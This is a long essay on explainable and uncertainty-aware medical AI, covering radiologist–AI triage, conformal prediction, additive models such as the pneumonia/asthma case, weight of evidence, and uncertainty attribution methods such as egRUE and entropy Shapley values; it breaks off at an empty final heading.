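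For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Ideal reasoners would do much more of the work together with the AI, but at $10,000 per missed finding, the AI would still handle 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist's reading wouldn't change the decision.

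When the AI's output is mid-range, this policy usually sends the case to a radiologist without showing her the AI's probability. Radiologists working alone make mistakes equivalent to 12.4 missed opacities per 100 patients. The most accurate policy leads to fewer mistakes and saves $4.90 of radiologist time per patient.

The calculation deals with one finding at a time, but a patient may have several, and the AI might be confident about one and unsure about another. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that radiologists may behave differently once they know how the hospital selects their cases. A radiologist who only gets the patients the AI was unsure about will presumably work out that these are the hard ones. The policy also depends on the panel's verdicts. If the AI is really closer to the median than to the 78th percentile, it should probably decide fewer cases alone.

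### Testing the model instead of explaining it

To run such a policy, a hospital needs to know how accurate the AI is in each range of its outputs, which it can find out by testing, without explanations of individual outputs. Some critics of explainable AI think medicine should treat opaque models this way in general.

One argument against requiring explanations from medical AI is that medicine often works without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. A doctor's judgement about how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment is often just as hard for others to inspect. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because removing more tissue seemed bound to prevent more recurrences of breast cancer, until clinical trials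 showed that the theory was false. If a hospital chooses a model it can explain over a more accurate one, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result. On this view, a hospital should test a model on the exact task it is meant for, compare it with current care in prospective trials, use it for nothing else, and keep checking it as conditions change.

People expect explanations to create trust, make an AI's decisions transparent and reduce bias. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that today's methods are unlikely to do this for decisions about individual patients. In a talk that the Schwartz Reisman Institute summarises in *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi instead proposes using explanations to help people audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws and biases.

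I find the argument persuasive where the AI decides alone, but less so where a person makes the final decision, as with the radiologists. They had seen the AI's test results, and only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought it was inaccurate, but they still combined its outputs badly with their own readings. Testing the AI by itself would not have revealed this, so a hospital that wants its radiologists to see the outputs has to test the radiologists and the AI together.

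Testing would also have to continue, because people change how they use an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year, and patient mortality hadn't changed. They may have learned when the AI is right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, and the experiment with CheXpert was too short to show either.

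### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is another way to convey doubt without explaining it. It replaces the single probability with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which works with any classifier:

1. Take some cases with known answers that the classifier did not train on. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true answer.
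2. Decide how often the set may miss the true answer, say 10% of the time. With 99 cases, sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible answer, and put an answer in the set if its score is no higher than the cutoff.

The guarantee depends on the new patient and the 99 earlier cases being exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. The score of the new patient's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The true answer is in the set if its score ranks 90 or lower, which has a probability of at least 90%. This holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

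Suppose the cutoff is 0.60, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.40. A patient at 0.51 then gets "disease or no disease", which is certain to be right but gives the doctor less information than the 0.51 did. The patient with conflicting findings and the patient with the blurred scan also get the same set. Sets are more useful when there are many possible diagnoses. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photos of skin conditions remotely and has little time for each patient. A short list could remind her of a condition she hadn't considered, although it wouldn't show how probable each one is.

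The 90% is also an average over patients. If 20 patients in every 100 get the set "disease or no disease", the set can't be wrong for any of them. All 10 permitted misses can then fall on the other 80, whose sets look the most decisive because they contain a single answer. The error rate for those 80 would be 12.5%.

Hullman and colleagues point out that applied papers sometimes mistakenly describe these sets as personalised measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Researchers can get approximate guarantees for groups they choose in advance, such as patients over 70, but this takes more data. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients, the new cases may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones, and the guarantee may not hold.

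### What an explanation would have to change

An explanation could help the radiologist whose own estimate is 0.50 by showing whether the AI's output rests on the opacity she has already counted. If it broke the 0.51 down into a base rate of 20% and a factor of 4.16 for that opacity, she could keep her estimate at 0.50. If the factor came from a second shadow, she could check the shadow and perhaps go up to 0.81. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the output, might show her the location but not the factor.

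Nobody in the experiment saw such a breakdown, so it is only a hypothesis that one would prevent double counting. If the explanation made the radiologist trust the AI more but she still treated its output as independent evidence, she would move from 0.59 toward 0.81, further from the right answer. If the explanation was unfaithful and attributed the network's output to the second shadow when the network had responded to the first, she would count the opacity twice without realizing it.

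*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, disagrees with Ghassemi and colleagues. It argues that even an explanation that only approximates a model's workings can improve a clinician's understanding of the model and make the two more accurate together. An experiment could settle whether this is true of radiologists and mid-range outputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, recommends comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same. To test for double counting, researchers would give every radiologist the same X-rays and probabilities, and give half of them the breakdown as well. If the hypothesis is right, the harm in the middle range should shrink for that half, and their estimates should not change when the AI has only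 found what they had already seen.

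## A pneumonia risk score built as a sum of evidence

A model can do well in every test on past patients and still endanger new ones. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they correctly assigned the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But another method in the project, which generated readable if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

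The pattern was real, because doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the pattern to send these patients home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients.

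### One curve for each finding

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model. Logistic regression gives each finding a fixed weight, so every extra year of age changes the log-odds by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

log-odds = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *b* is a constant, *x*₁ might be the patient's age, and *f*₁ is the curve that converts age into log-odds. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is flat up to about 50, climbs steeply between 66 and 90, and then levels off. It gives −0.27 to anyone under 50 and 0.35 to an 86-year-old. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of death by 1.9. The full version, called GA2M, also has ten terms for pairs of findings, such as age and cancer. A heat map can show each pair.

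The dataset covered 14,199 patients with 46 features each, and 10.86% of them died. Caruana and colleagues also used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, a larger task with 195,901 training patients and 3,956 features. The table shows how often each model ranked a random pair of patients correctly.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
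| Logistic regression | 84.3% | 75.2% |
| Random forest | 84.6% | 76.7% |
| Boosted trees | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Additive model | 85.4% | 78.0% |
| GA2M | 85.8% | 78.3% |

This comparison leaves out the neural network. Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression on the pneumonia data at about 2 points, while GA2M's lead is 1.4. So GA2M matched or beat the tree methods, but it didn't clearly beat the neural network, whose opacity had worried the researchers. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk to the AAAS, an American scientific society, Caruana judged newer additive models to be about as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

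Researchers have also built neural additive models, in which a separate small neural network produces each curve. Each network takes only one finding as input, so a plot of its output for every value of that finding completely describes what it does, even though its inner workings are as opaque as any other neural network's.

### Finding the asthma term and changing it

The asthma problem was easy to find in GA2M because the model consists of 56 graphs, and one of them showed a negative score for asthma. A doctor can set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms.

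Two more graphs looked suspicious because they showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk. Perhaps these patients, too, get treatment early. In his AAAS talk, Caruana added heart disease. He believes that the neural network of the 1990s had learned the same pattern for chest pain and heart disease, but nobody noticed because the rule-based method happened not to produce rules about them. If he is right, removing asthma from the network would still have left it unsafe.

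Testing on past patients would have favoured the unedited model, because the patients with asthma in the test set had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) points out that whether such a model is correct depends on its use. It suits a health insurer estimating how many patients will die under current care, but it needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide on treatment. This complicates the advice of Ghassemi and colleagues to test opaque models instead of explaining them. The prospective trials they call for could reveal the problem, but possibly only after some patients had been harmed.

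Editing the asthma term also has risks. Few people with asthma stayed at home, so the data can't show how high the edited term should be, and a doctor has to choose the value. Removing the feature before training may be worse than editing its term afterwards, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from a correlated finding such as wheezing.

### Adding up one patient's evidence

For the invented woman with a shadow on her scan and a normal blood test, Bayes' rule gave the odds as a product of the base-rate odds and two likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns this product into the same kind of sum:

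log-odds = ln(base-rate odds) + ln(likelihood ratio of the scan) + ln(likelihood ratio of the blood test)

Adding the natural logarithms of the prior odds (0.25) and the two likelihood ratios (16 and 0.26) gives −1.39 + 2.77 − 1.35, or about 0.04, which is the log-odds of 0.51. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and propose using it to explain classifiers. They see an advantage in giving the base rate its own line, because people, including experts, often neglect base rates.

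The conflict behind the 0.51 now appears as a large positive term next to a negative one, while the man with the blurred scan has only a scan term of 0.04.

The terms can also help the woman's doctor decide which test to repeat. An abnormal blood value occurs in 87% of people with pneumonia and 50% of healthy people, so it adds 0.55 to the score. A scan without a shadow occurs in 20% of people with pneumonia and 95% of healthy people, so it subtracts 1.56.

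| What a repeat test shows | Sum | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both findings were right | −1.39 + 2.77 − 1.35 = 0.04 | 51% |
| The blood value is abnormal after all | −1.39 + 2.77 + 0.55 = 1.93 | 87% |
| The shadow was an artefact | −1.39 − 1.56 − 1.35 = −4.30 | 1% |

If the doctor's threshold for treatment is 10%, she would already treat at 51%, and a different blood result would only make her surer. Only the scan could change her mind. With a threshold of 70%, she would not treat yet, and only the blood test could change that. (A second scan would expose an artefact, but an old scar would show up again.)

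Two patients in the readmission study had almost the same predicted risk, about 93%, for different reasons. The first had been in hospital 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The second patient's six largest terms were all for drugs, most of them used to treat cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. Those six terms add up to 1.54, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7.

When a score has thousands of terms, a display has to leave most of them out, which can hide the conflict again. Caruana and colleagues list only the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most, so a reader can't see what lowered it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention the statistician I. J. Good's rule of thumb of showing only weights of evidence beyond 2 in either direction. In natural logarithms, the woman's shadow would pass this cutoff but her blood test would not. Her doctor would see one strong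 finding for the disease and none against it, which wouldn't explain the 0.51.

A missing test can also count as evidence. The pneumonia data recorded blood urea as 0 when nobody had measured it, and the model gave those patients a lower risk. Doctors presumably skip the test when a patient looks healthy, so the pattern may help prediction. But it would mislead in a hospital where the test is missing because the laboratory is closed.

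### Should high-stakes models always be readable?

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin for the view that high-stakes decisions always call for a model that is readable by design. The argument is strong when the alternative is an opaque model with a separate explanation. If a simple explanation matched the opaque model on every case, a hospital could use the explanation as its model. Otherwise, a doctor can't know whether her patient is one of the exceptions. An additive model avoids this problem because its terms are the calculation itself. The pneumonia results also suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small.

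One objection is that readable models are sometimes much less accurate. On the other pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, logistic regression trailed the neural network by 9 points, and the evidence here doesn't show that an additive model would have closed that gap. If it hadn't, a hospital that insisted on a readable model would have misjudged more patients, which is the harm that Ghassemi and colleagues warn about.

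Another objection is that people may not understand a model even if they can read it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested their method with ten machine learning practitioners, and seven struggled with base rates during the tutorial. Most participants then used the tool to answer questions about a model correctly, but two answered wrongly because they confused negative evidence with negative input values. Doctors also won't check every term in the readmission model, which has more than 4,000.

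Rudin's position seems right as a default for a table with a few dozen named findings, since a developer can easily train an additive model and measure how much accuracy it would lose. The case for it is much weaker with images.

Weight of evidence can also explain an opaque model. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to the opaque model's outputs and use it to estimate how probable each finding is under each class. This loses the guarantee of an exact sum, because the terms are only as faithful as the second model.

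### Evidence without a recommendation

So far, the doctor has seen both the risk and the sum that explains it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that the software should often withhold its answer. He compares two friends, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends that advice, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. In an informal survey at one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

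Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, which they then accept or reject without much thought. Experts usually start with a few plausible hypotheses and look for evidence that supports or undermines each one. A tool like Prudence would let a doctor pick a diagnosis and show her the findings for and against it, then do the same for the next diagnosis. Miller recommends this for decisions with serious consequences where the person has time to explore, not for routine ones.

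Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 laypeople, who judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's answer and the weight of evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no answer. The model gave the wrong answer for half of the 12 houses.

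| What participants saw | Brier score (lower is better) | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Only the evidence for the answer | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for all three prices | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

The third group had the best score and took no longer than the others. But when a model is wrong half the time, any design that makes people rely on it less has an advantage. The third group followed wrong answers 21 percentage points less often than the first group, but rejected right answers 7 points more often. If these rates held for a better model, the first group's design would lead to fewer mistakes once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one. People would probably adjust to a better model, so this figure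 is only a rough guide.

Showing all the evidence doesn't help when the evidence is misleading. In a second experiment with 95 people, every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices judged one expensive house to be medium-priced, because the evidence favored that price.

In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 laypeople whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy was similar in all groups, but participants who explored evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation.

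The groups did differ in how much evidence they needed before they answered yes. Benk and Miller measured this with a threshold that is 0 when a person is equally prone to misses and false alarms. Without AI the threshold was about 1.16, so people were more likely to miss a theme that was present than to report one that was absent. Recommendations alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone left it roughly unchanged. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and it would be a serious one for a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person. But the participants were too reluctant to answer yes to begin with, and a lower threshold could be an improvement where a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test.

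Clinicians may like to check a prediction against their own view even without a list of evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study of the development of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of the prediction did, because they could compare it with their own assessment. The study involved only three clinicians and nine infants. Because the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, the study provides evidence about their trust in the model but can't show whether it would improve their decisions.

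### Explanations in the form of arguments

Doctors rarely explain a diagnosis to each other as a sum. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, turned a model's output into short arguments and showed them to eight physicians from two epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of sudden loss of consciousness, which could be an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. For each case they saw three arguments:

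- two findings that make the diagnosis likely;
- findings that, had they been different, would have pointed to each of the other diagnoses;
- findings that rule the other diagnoses out.

The physicians found the first kind the easiest to understand and the most plausible. But most would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the arguments were or how uncertain the prediction was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, regardless of how clear the case was. Their own explanations often ruled out other diagnoses, although they gave low ratings to the software's arguments of this kind.

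The study provides little evidence about doubtful cases, because the physicians were confident and all agreed on the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. Its arguments were also not always faithful to the model. An attribution method picked the two findings that had most influenced the prediction, but if the medical experts hadn't listed a finding as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was on the list. This made the argument more plausible, but it could have hidden an effect like that of asthma in the pneumonia model. The replacement is especially unfortunate because the model was a Bayesian network, a type that Liedeker and colleagues themselves describe as readable without a separate explanation method.

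### What the terms can't tell a doctor

A term in an additive model is an exact part of the prediction, but it needn't describe a property of the disease. The asthma term accurately reflected the model and the data, yet a doctor who read it as a cause would have concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and can change when someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model.

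In the extreme case, the same finding appears twice. Suppose the invented woman's record contains both the shadow and a written note of it, and that the two always occur together. An additive model can divide the 2.77 between them in any way without changing its predictions. It can give each 1.385, or give one 5.00 and the other −2.23. The second split makes one finding look like two in strong conflict.

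Other ways of computing the terms handle the copy differently. Le and colleagues used naive Bayes, which treats all findings as independent. It would count the shadow twice and put the woman's risk at 94%, the same mistake that the radiologists made with the AI's output. The formula of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoids double counting by counting only what each finding adds to the ones before it. The first copy then gets 2.77 and the second gets 0, but which copy comes first may be arbitrary. When findings overlap, a doctor is safer reading their combined term than the separate ones.

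Even without overlap, the size of a term depends on where its zero is set. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. The woman's sum would then be −2.33 + 3.46 − 1.09. The total is still 0.04, but the shadow looks stronger and the blood test weaker, so a doctor needs to know what each finding is compared with.

Images may not have useful terms to read. A shadow is a pattern across thousands of pixels, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel can't capture it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest grouping neighbouring pixels into patches, which gives a doctor fewer terms to read but doesn't tell her what a patch shows. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) instead applies weight of evidence to concepts in photographs of skin, so the terms for and against each diagnosis refer to something a dermatologist might recognise.

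## Tracing uncertainty in blood-cell images to input features

A doctor can't read a photograph of a blood cell as a short sum of named findings, but she can still ask which parts of it make a classifier's output uncertain. Uncertainty attribution gives each input feature, such as a pixel or a lab value, a share of the prediction's *uncertainty*, whereas ordinary feature attribution divides up the prediction itself. The same feature can matter for both. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a house far larger than most in the training data, whose size strongly affects the predicted price and also makes that price uncertain.

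In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) apply uncertainty attribution to medical records, retinal scans and blood-cell images. They want doctors to learn why a prediction is uncertain and which tests could reduce that uncertainty.

### How a bad reconstruction becomes a warning

Their method is the Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate, or egRUE. The first layers of the classifier (the encoder) compress the input into a smaller set of numbers, and the remaining layers compute the prediction from those numbers. Wang and colleagues train another network, the decoder, to rebuild the input from the same numbers. The decoder learns from the same cases as the classifier, so it should rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Classifiers also tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, so a bad reconstruction can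 be a sign that the prediction is less reliable.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each feature, take the absolute difference between its actual value and its rebuilt value. This is its reconstruction error.
2. Estimate how much the feature contributed to the prediction. The method subtracts the feature's value in a training case from its value in the new case, multiplies the difference by the slope of the output (how fast the output changes with the feature), and averages the result over many training cases.
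3. Drop the signs of these contributions and divide each by their total, so that they become weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each feature's reconstruction error by its weight. The product is the feature's share, and the sum of all shares is the uncertainty score.

Here is an invented image with only three regions:

| Region | Reconstruction error | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
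| Rest of the cell | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Background | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The uncertainty score is 0.35, and most of it comes from the nucleus. Without the weights, the background would contribute the most, even though it hardly affects the prediction.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 71-year-old man for whom a model wrongly predicted lung cancer. His uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker", 0.24 from his sex and 0.11 from alcohol. An oncologist who saw this said that a yes or no was not enough and that one would have to know how much he smokes. That is a good suggestion, but it came from the oncologist; the 0.48 only means that the decoder rebuilt the "yes" poorly and that smoking weighed heavily in the prediction. No test can reduce the 0.24 for being male. The man's body mass index of 17.7 contributed 0.00. Wang and colleagues call this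 index good, but it is below the usual healthy range, which starts at 18.5, and weight loss can be a symptom of lung cancer.

### Comparison with plain entropy

A useful uncertainty score is high where the classifier is wrong. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between uncertainty and error was 151% to 330% higher for egRUE than for ensembles of neural networks. The 330% figure matches their data on colorectal cancer, where the ensembles' uncertainty correlated negatively with error (−0.26), and a percentage gain over a negative number means very little. The entropy of a single network's output, which takes almost no extra computing, was a much stronger baseline. The table compares it with egRUE on health records from Singapore.

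| Measure | Lung cancer: egRUE | Lung cancer: entropy | Colorectal cancer: egRUE | Colorectal cancer: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with error | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| How often a wrong prediction gets a higher score than a right one | 84% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Error rate among the most certain predictions | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

For lung cancer, the differences in the first two rows are much smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

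egRUE did best at recognising images unlike the training data. Given one blood-cell image from the original collection and one from a different dataset, it gave the higher uncertainty to the outside image 99.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ensembles and 65.7% for entropy. This is what one would hope for from a reconstruction error, but it makes another result harder to interpret. On blood cells, egRUE ranked wrong predictions above right ones 93% of the time, and half of the test images came from that outside dataset. If the classifier made most of its mistakes on those images, a score that merely detected where an image came from would also have done well.

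### Five experts and nine blood cells

Wang and colleagues then asked five medical experts to judge nine of the classifier's predictions about blood cells. Three were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. For each prediction, the experts first saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and rated how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw a map of the regions with the largest uncertainty shares and said whether it raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the prediction.

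Before seeing the maps, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent people from relying too much on a model. But half of those 30 responses were about predictions with low uncertainty, where the score gave the experts a reason to agree. Nobody judged the cells without a score, so the study can't show whether the scores made experts more or less likely to agree with wrong predictions.

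The maps tended to raise experts' confidence in the right predictions and lower it in the wrong predictions that had high uncertainty. For the wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses an expert became more confident in a wrong answer. In all four, the expert gave a similar reason, that the map agreed with what they had found doubtful about the cell. Such agreement may make the map plausible, but it doesn't support the predicted label.

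This study is very small. It collected 15 responses for each kind of prediction, relied on the experts' own reports of changes in their confidence, and had no comparison group that went without the maps. Each expert gave six of the 30 responses to wrong predictions, so those responses weren't independent. Even if they had been, 12 of 30 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

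### Dividing entropy between two findings

Uncertainty attribution doesn't need a decoder. Another approach divides up the entropy of the output with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, set out the formula. For a finding *j* among *n* findings, it is

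share of *j* = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *H*(*S* and *j*) − *H*(*S*) ]

Here *S* runs over every set of findings that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the number of findings in the set, and *H*(*S*) is the entropy when only those findings are known. This is equivalent to revealing the findings one at a time, noting how much the entropy changes when *j* is revealed, and averaging this change over all possible orders.

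For the invented woman with the shadow and the normal blood test, the entropy is 0.72 bits before any finding (a risk of 20%), 0.72 given the scan alone (80%), 0.33 given the blood test alone (6%) and 1.00 given both (51%). Two findings can arrive in only two orders:

| Order | Change from the scan | Change from the blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Scan first | 0.72 → 0.72, or 0 | 0.72 → 1.00, or +0.28 |
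| Blood test first | 0.33 → 1.00, or +0.67 | 0.72 → 0.33, or −0.39 |
| Average (the Shapley share) | +0.33 | −0.06 |

Apart from rounding, the shares add up to the rise from 0.72 to 1.00 bits. The doubt arises because the two findings contradict each other. The scan by itself doesn't change the entropy, because a risk of 80% is exactly as uncertain as a risk of 20%, and the blood test's share of −0.06 is the average of a large fall and a large rise. A doctor who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the scan causes all the doubt and that the blood test slightly reduces it. She would probably repeat the scan, even though the blood test is the one that could change her decision if she only treats above a risk of 70%.

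Another woman has a fainter shadow on her scan, with a likelihood ratio of 4.16, and her blood test is uninformative because of a drug she takes. Her risk is also 51%. The scan's share is +0.28 and the blood test's is 0, so her display looks almost the same as the first woman's, although her findings don't conflict.

A separate line for the pair of findings would show the difference. Alone, the first woman's scan changes the entropy by 0 and her blood test changes it by −0.39. The remaining +0.67 appears only when both findings are present, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each. For the woman with the fainter shadow, the pair adds nothing. Entropy has no direction, so even with this line the doctor couldn't see which finding is evidence for the disease. She could see that directly from the exact terms of an additive model.

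The shares also depend on how one handles the hidden findings. The figures above use the woman's risk given only the known findings. That risk is hard to compute for a model with many features, so Koenen and colleagues fill in the hidden findings with other patients' values and average the resulting entropies. If those patients come from the population behind the woman's figures, the four entropies become 0.34, 0.74, 0.28 and 1.00. The scan's share is then +0.56 and the blood test's is +0.10, so the blood test now seems to *increase* the doubt, even though the patient, the model and its output are the same as before.

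### Naming what the classifier confuses

Some older methods gave doctors more information than a share. *Deliberative Explanations*, which Wang and Vasconcelos published in 2019, lists a network's "insecurities", each consisting of an image region and the two classes that the network confuses there. For a doubtful blood cell, such a list might mark the nucleus and name "mature neutrophil" and "immature granulocyte", two kinds of white blood cell, where egRUE would only mark the nucleus. Wang and Vasconcelos found that the marked regions tended to show attributes that different classes share. Such regions are weak evidence, which is a different problem from two regions that clearly point to different classes. Their 2023 paper, *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, combines these lists with other explanations, including ones for why a network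 did not choose an alternative class.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues developed counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations soon after the 2019 paper. The method uses a generative model, which can produce realistic new inputs, to find a similar input with a more certain prediction. The differences between the two inputs show what the uncertainty depends on. For the woman with the shadow, the obvious candidates are a version without the shadow, where her risk would be 1%, and a version with an abnormal blood test, where it would be 87%. A doctor who saw both would understand the conflict between the scan and the blood test, but one who saw only the first might again attribute the uncertainty to the scan. Wang, Duell and colleagues avoid this approach because it relies on artificial data, and they prefer to explain the patient's actual image.

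### Do the shares describe the model?

The egRUE score is not directly connected to the probability the doctor sees. An image that the decoder rebuilds perfectly gets a score of 0, even if the classifier's output is 0.51. This could easily happen with the woman who has the shadow, because shadows and normal blood tests are both common. The man with the blurred scan might get a high score if such scans were rare in the training data. So egRUE may warn a doctor about unusual inputs, but it can miss a conflict between ordinary findings.

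A good encoder throws away details that don't matter for the diagnosis, and a score can be high just because the decoder can't rebuild them. The weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the shape of a nucleus mattered a great deal to the prediction and the decoder failed only on its texture, the nucleus would still get a large share.

Wang and colleagues prove that the prediction error always lies between two fixed multiples of the unweighted reconstruction error, but their proof assumes a network without nonlinear functions in which no layer loses any information. The result would also mean that a perfectly reconstructed input always gets a perfect prediction. That is impossible for patients with a true risk of 51%, since some of them turn out to be sick and others healthy.

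The weights depend on the comparison cases. The 71-year-old man's smoking gets a large weight when he is compared with people in the training data. If he were compared only with other smokers, the difference in step 2 would be zero, and smoking would account for none of the uncertainty. Neither comparison is wrong, but a doctor would have to know which one the software uses.

Nobody knows the true shares for a real network, so researchers have to test attribution methods indirectly. In March 2026, Schiller and colleagues put together eight metrics for doing this. They check whether

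- uncertainty falls when one replaces the features with the largest shares;
- the shares stay the same when one repeats the calculation with new random numbers (two metrics);
- similar inputs get similar shares;
- the shares concentrate on a few features;
- the shares respond as expected to added uncertainty (three metrics).

They applied the metrics to methods that randomly switch off parts of a network to get many versions of it. These methods compute feature attributions for each version and use the variance of a feature's attributions as its share of the uncertainty. They can therefore assign uncertainty to features even when the output doesn't vary. Suppose one version of a network gives a patient's scan +3 and her blood test −3, in log-odds, and another gives them +1 and −1. Both versions output 0.50, yet each finding gets a variance of 1. The covariance between the two findings' attributions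 would cancel these variances, but the shares don't include it.

The results differed sharply between methods and between datasets. On wine-quality data, gradient-based methods gave nearly the same ranking of features when the calculation was repeated, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. For Shapley values estimated by random sampling, the correlation was close to 0. Schiller and colleagues had expected this, because random sampling breaks an assumption of the approach. When they pushed a feature far outside its normal range, it usually moved up the ranking with gradient methods and down with sampling methods. On images of handwritten digits, inverting the colours of small patches moved those patches down the ranking with every method.

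The test of replacing features comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but it was unreliable on images. The attribution methods largely agreed on which cases scored well in this test for the wine data, with a correlation of 0.82, but not for the digits, where the correlation was 0.04. One reason may be that replacing a feature can make an input unlike anything in the training data, which adds uncertainty instead of removing it. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is sufficient, and they present their results as illustrations. They didn't test egRUE or any medical data. It is mildly encouraging that egRUE uses gradients, but the tests were least informative on images, which include blood-cell pictures.

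### When two explanations disagree

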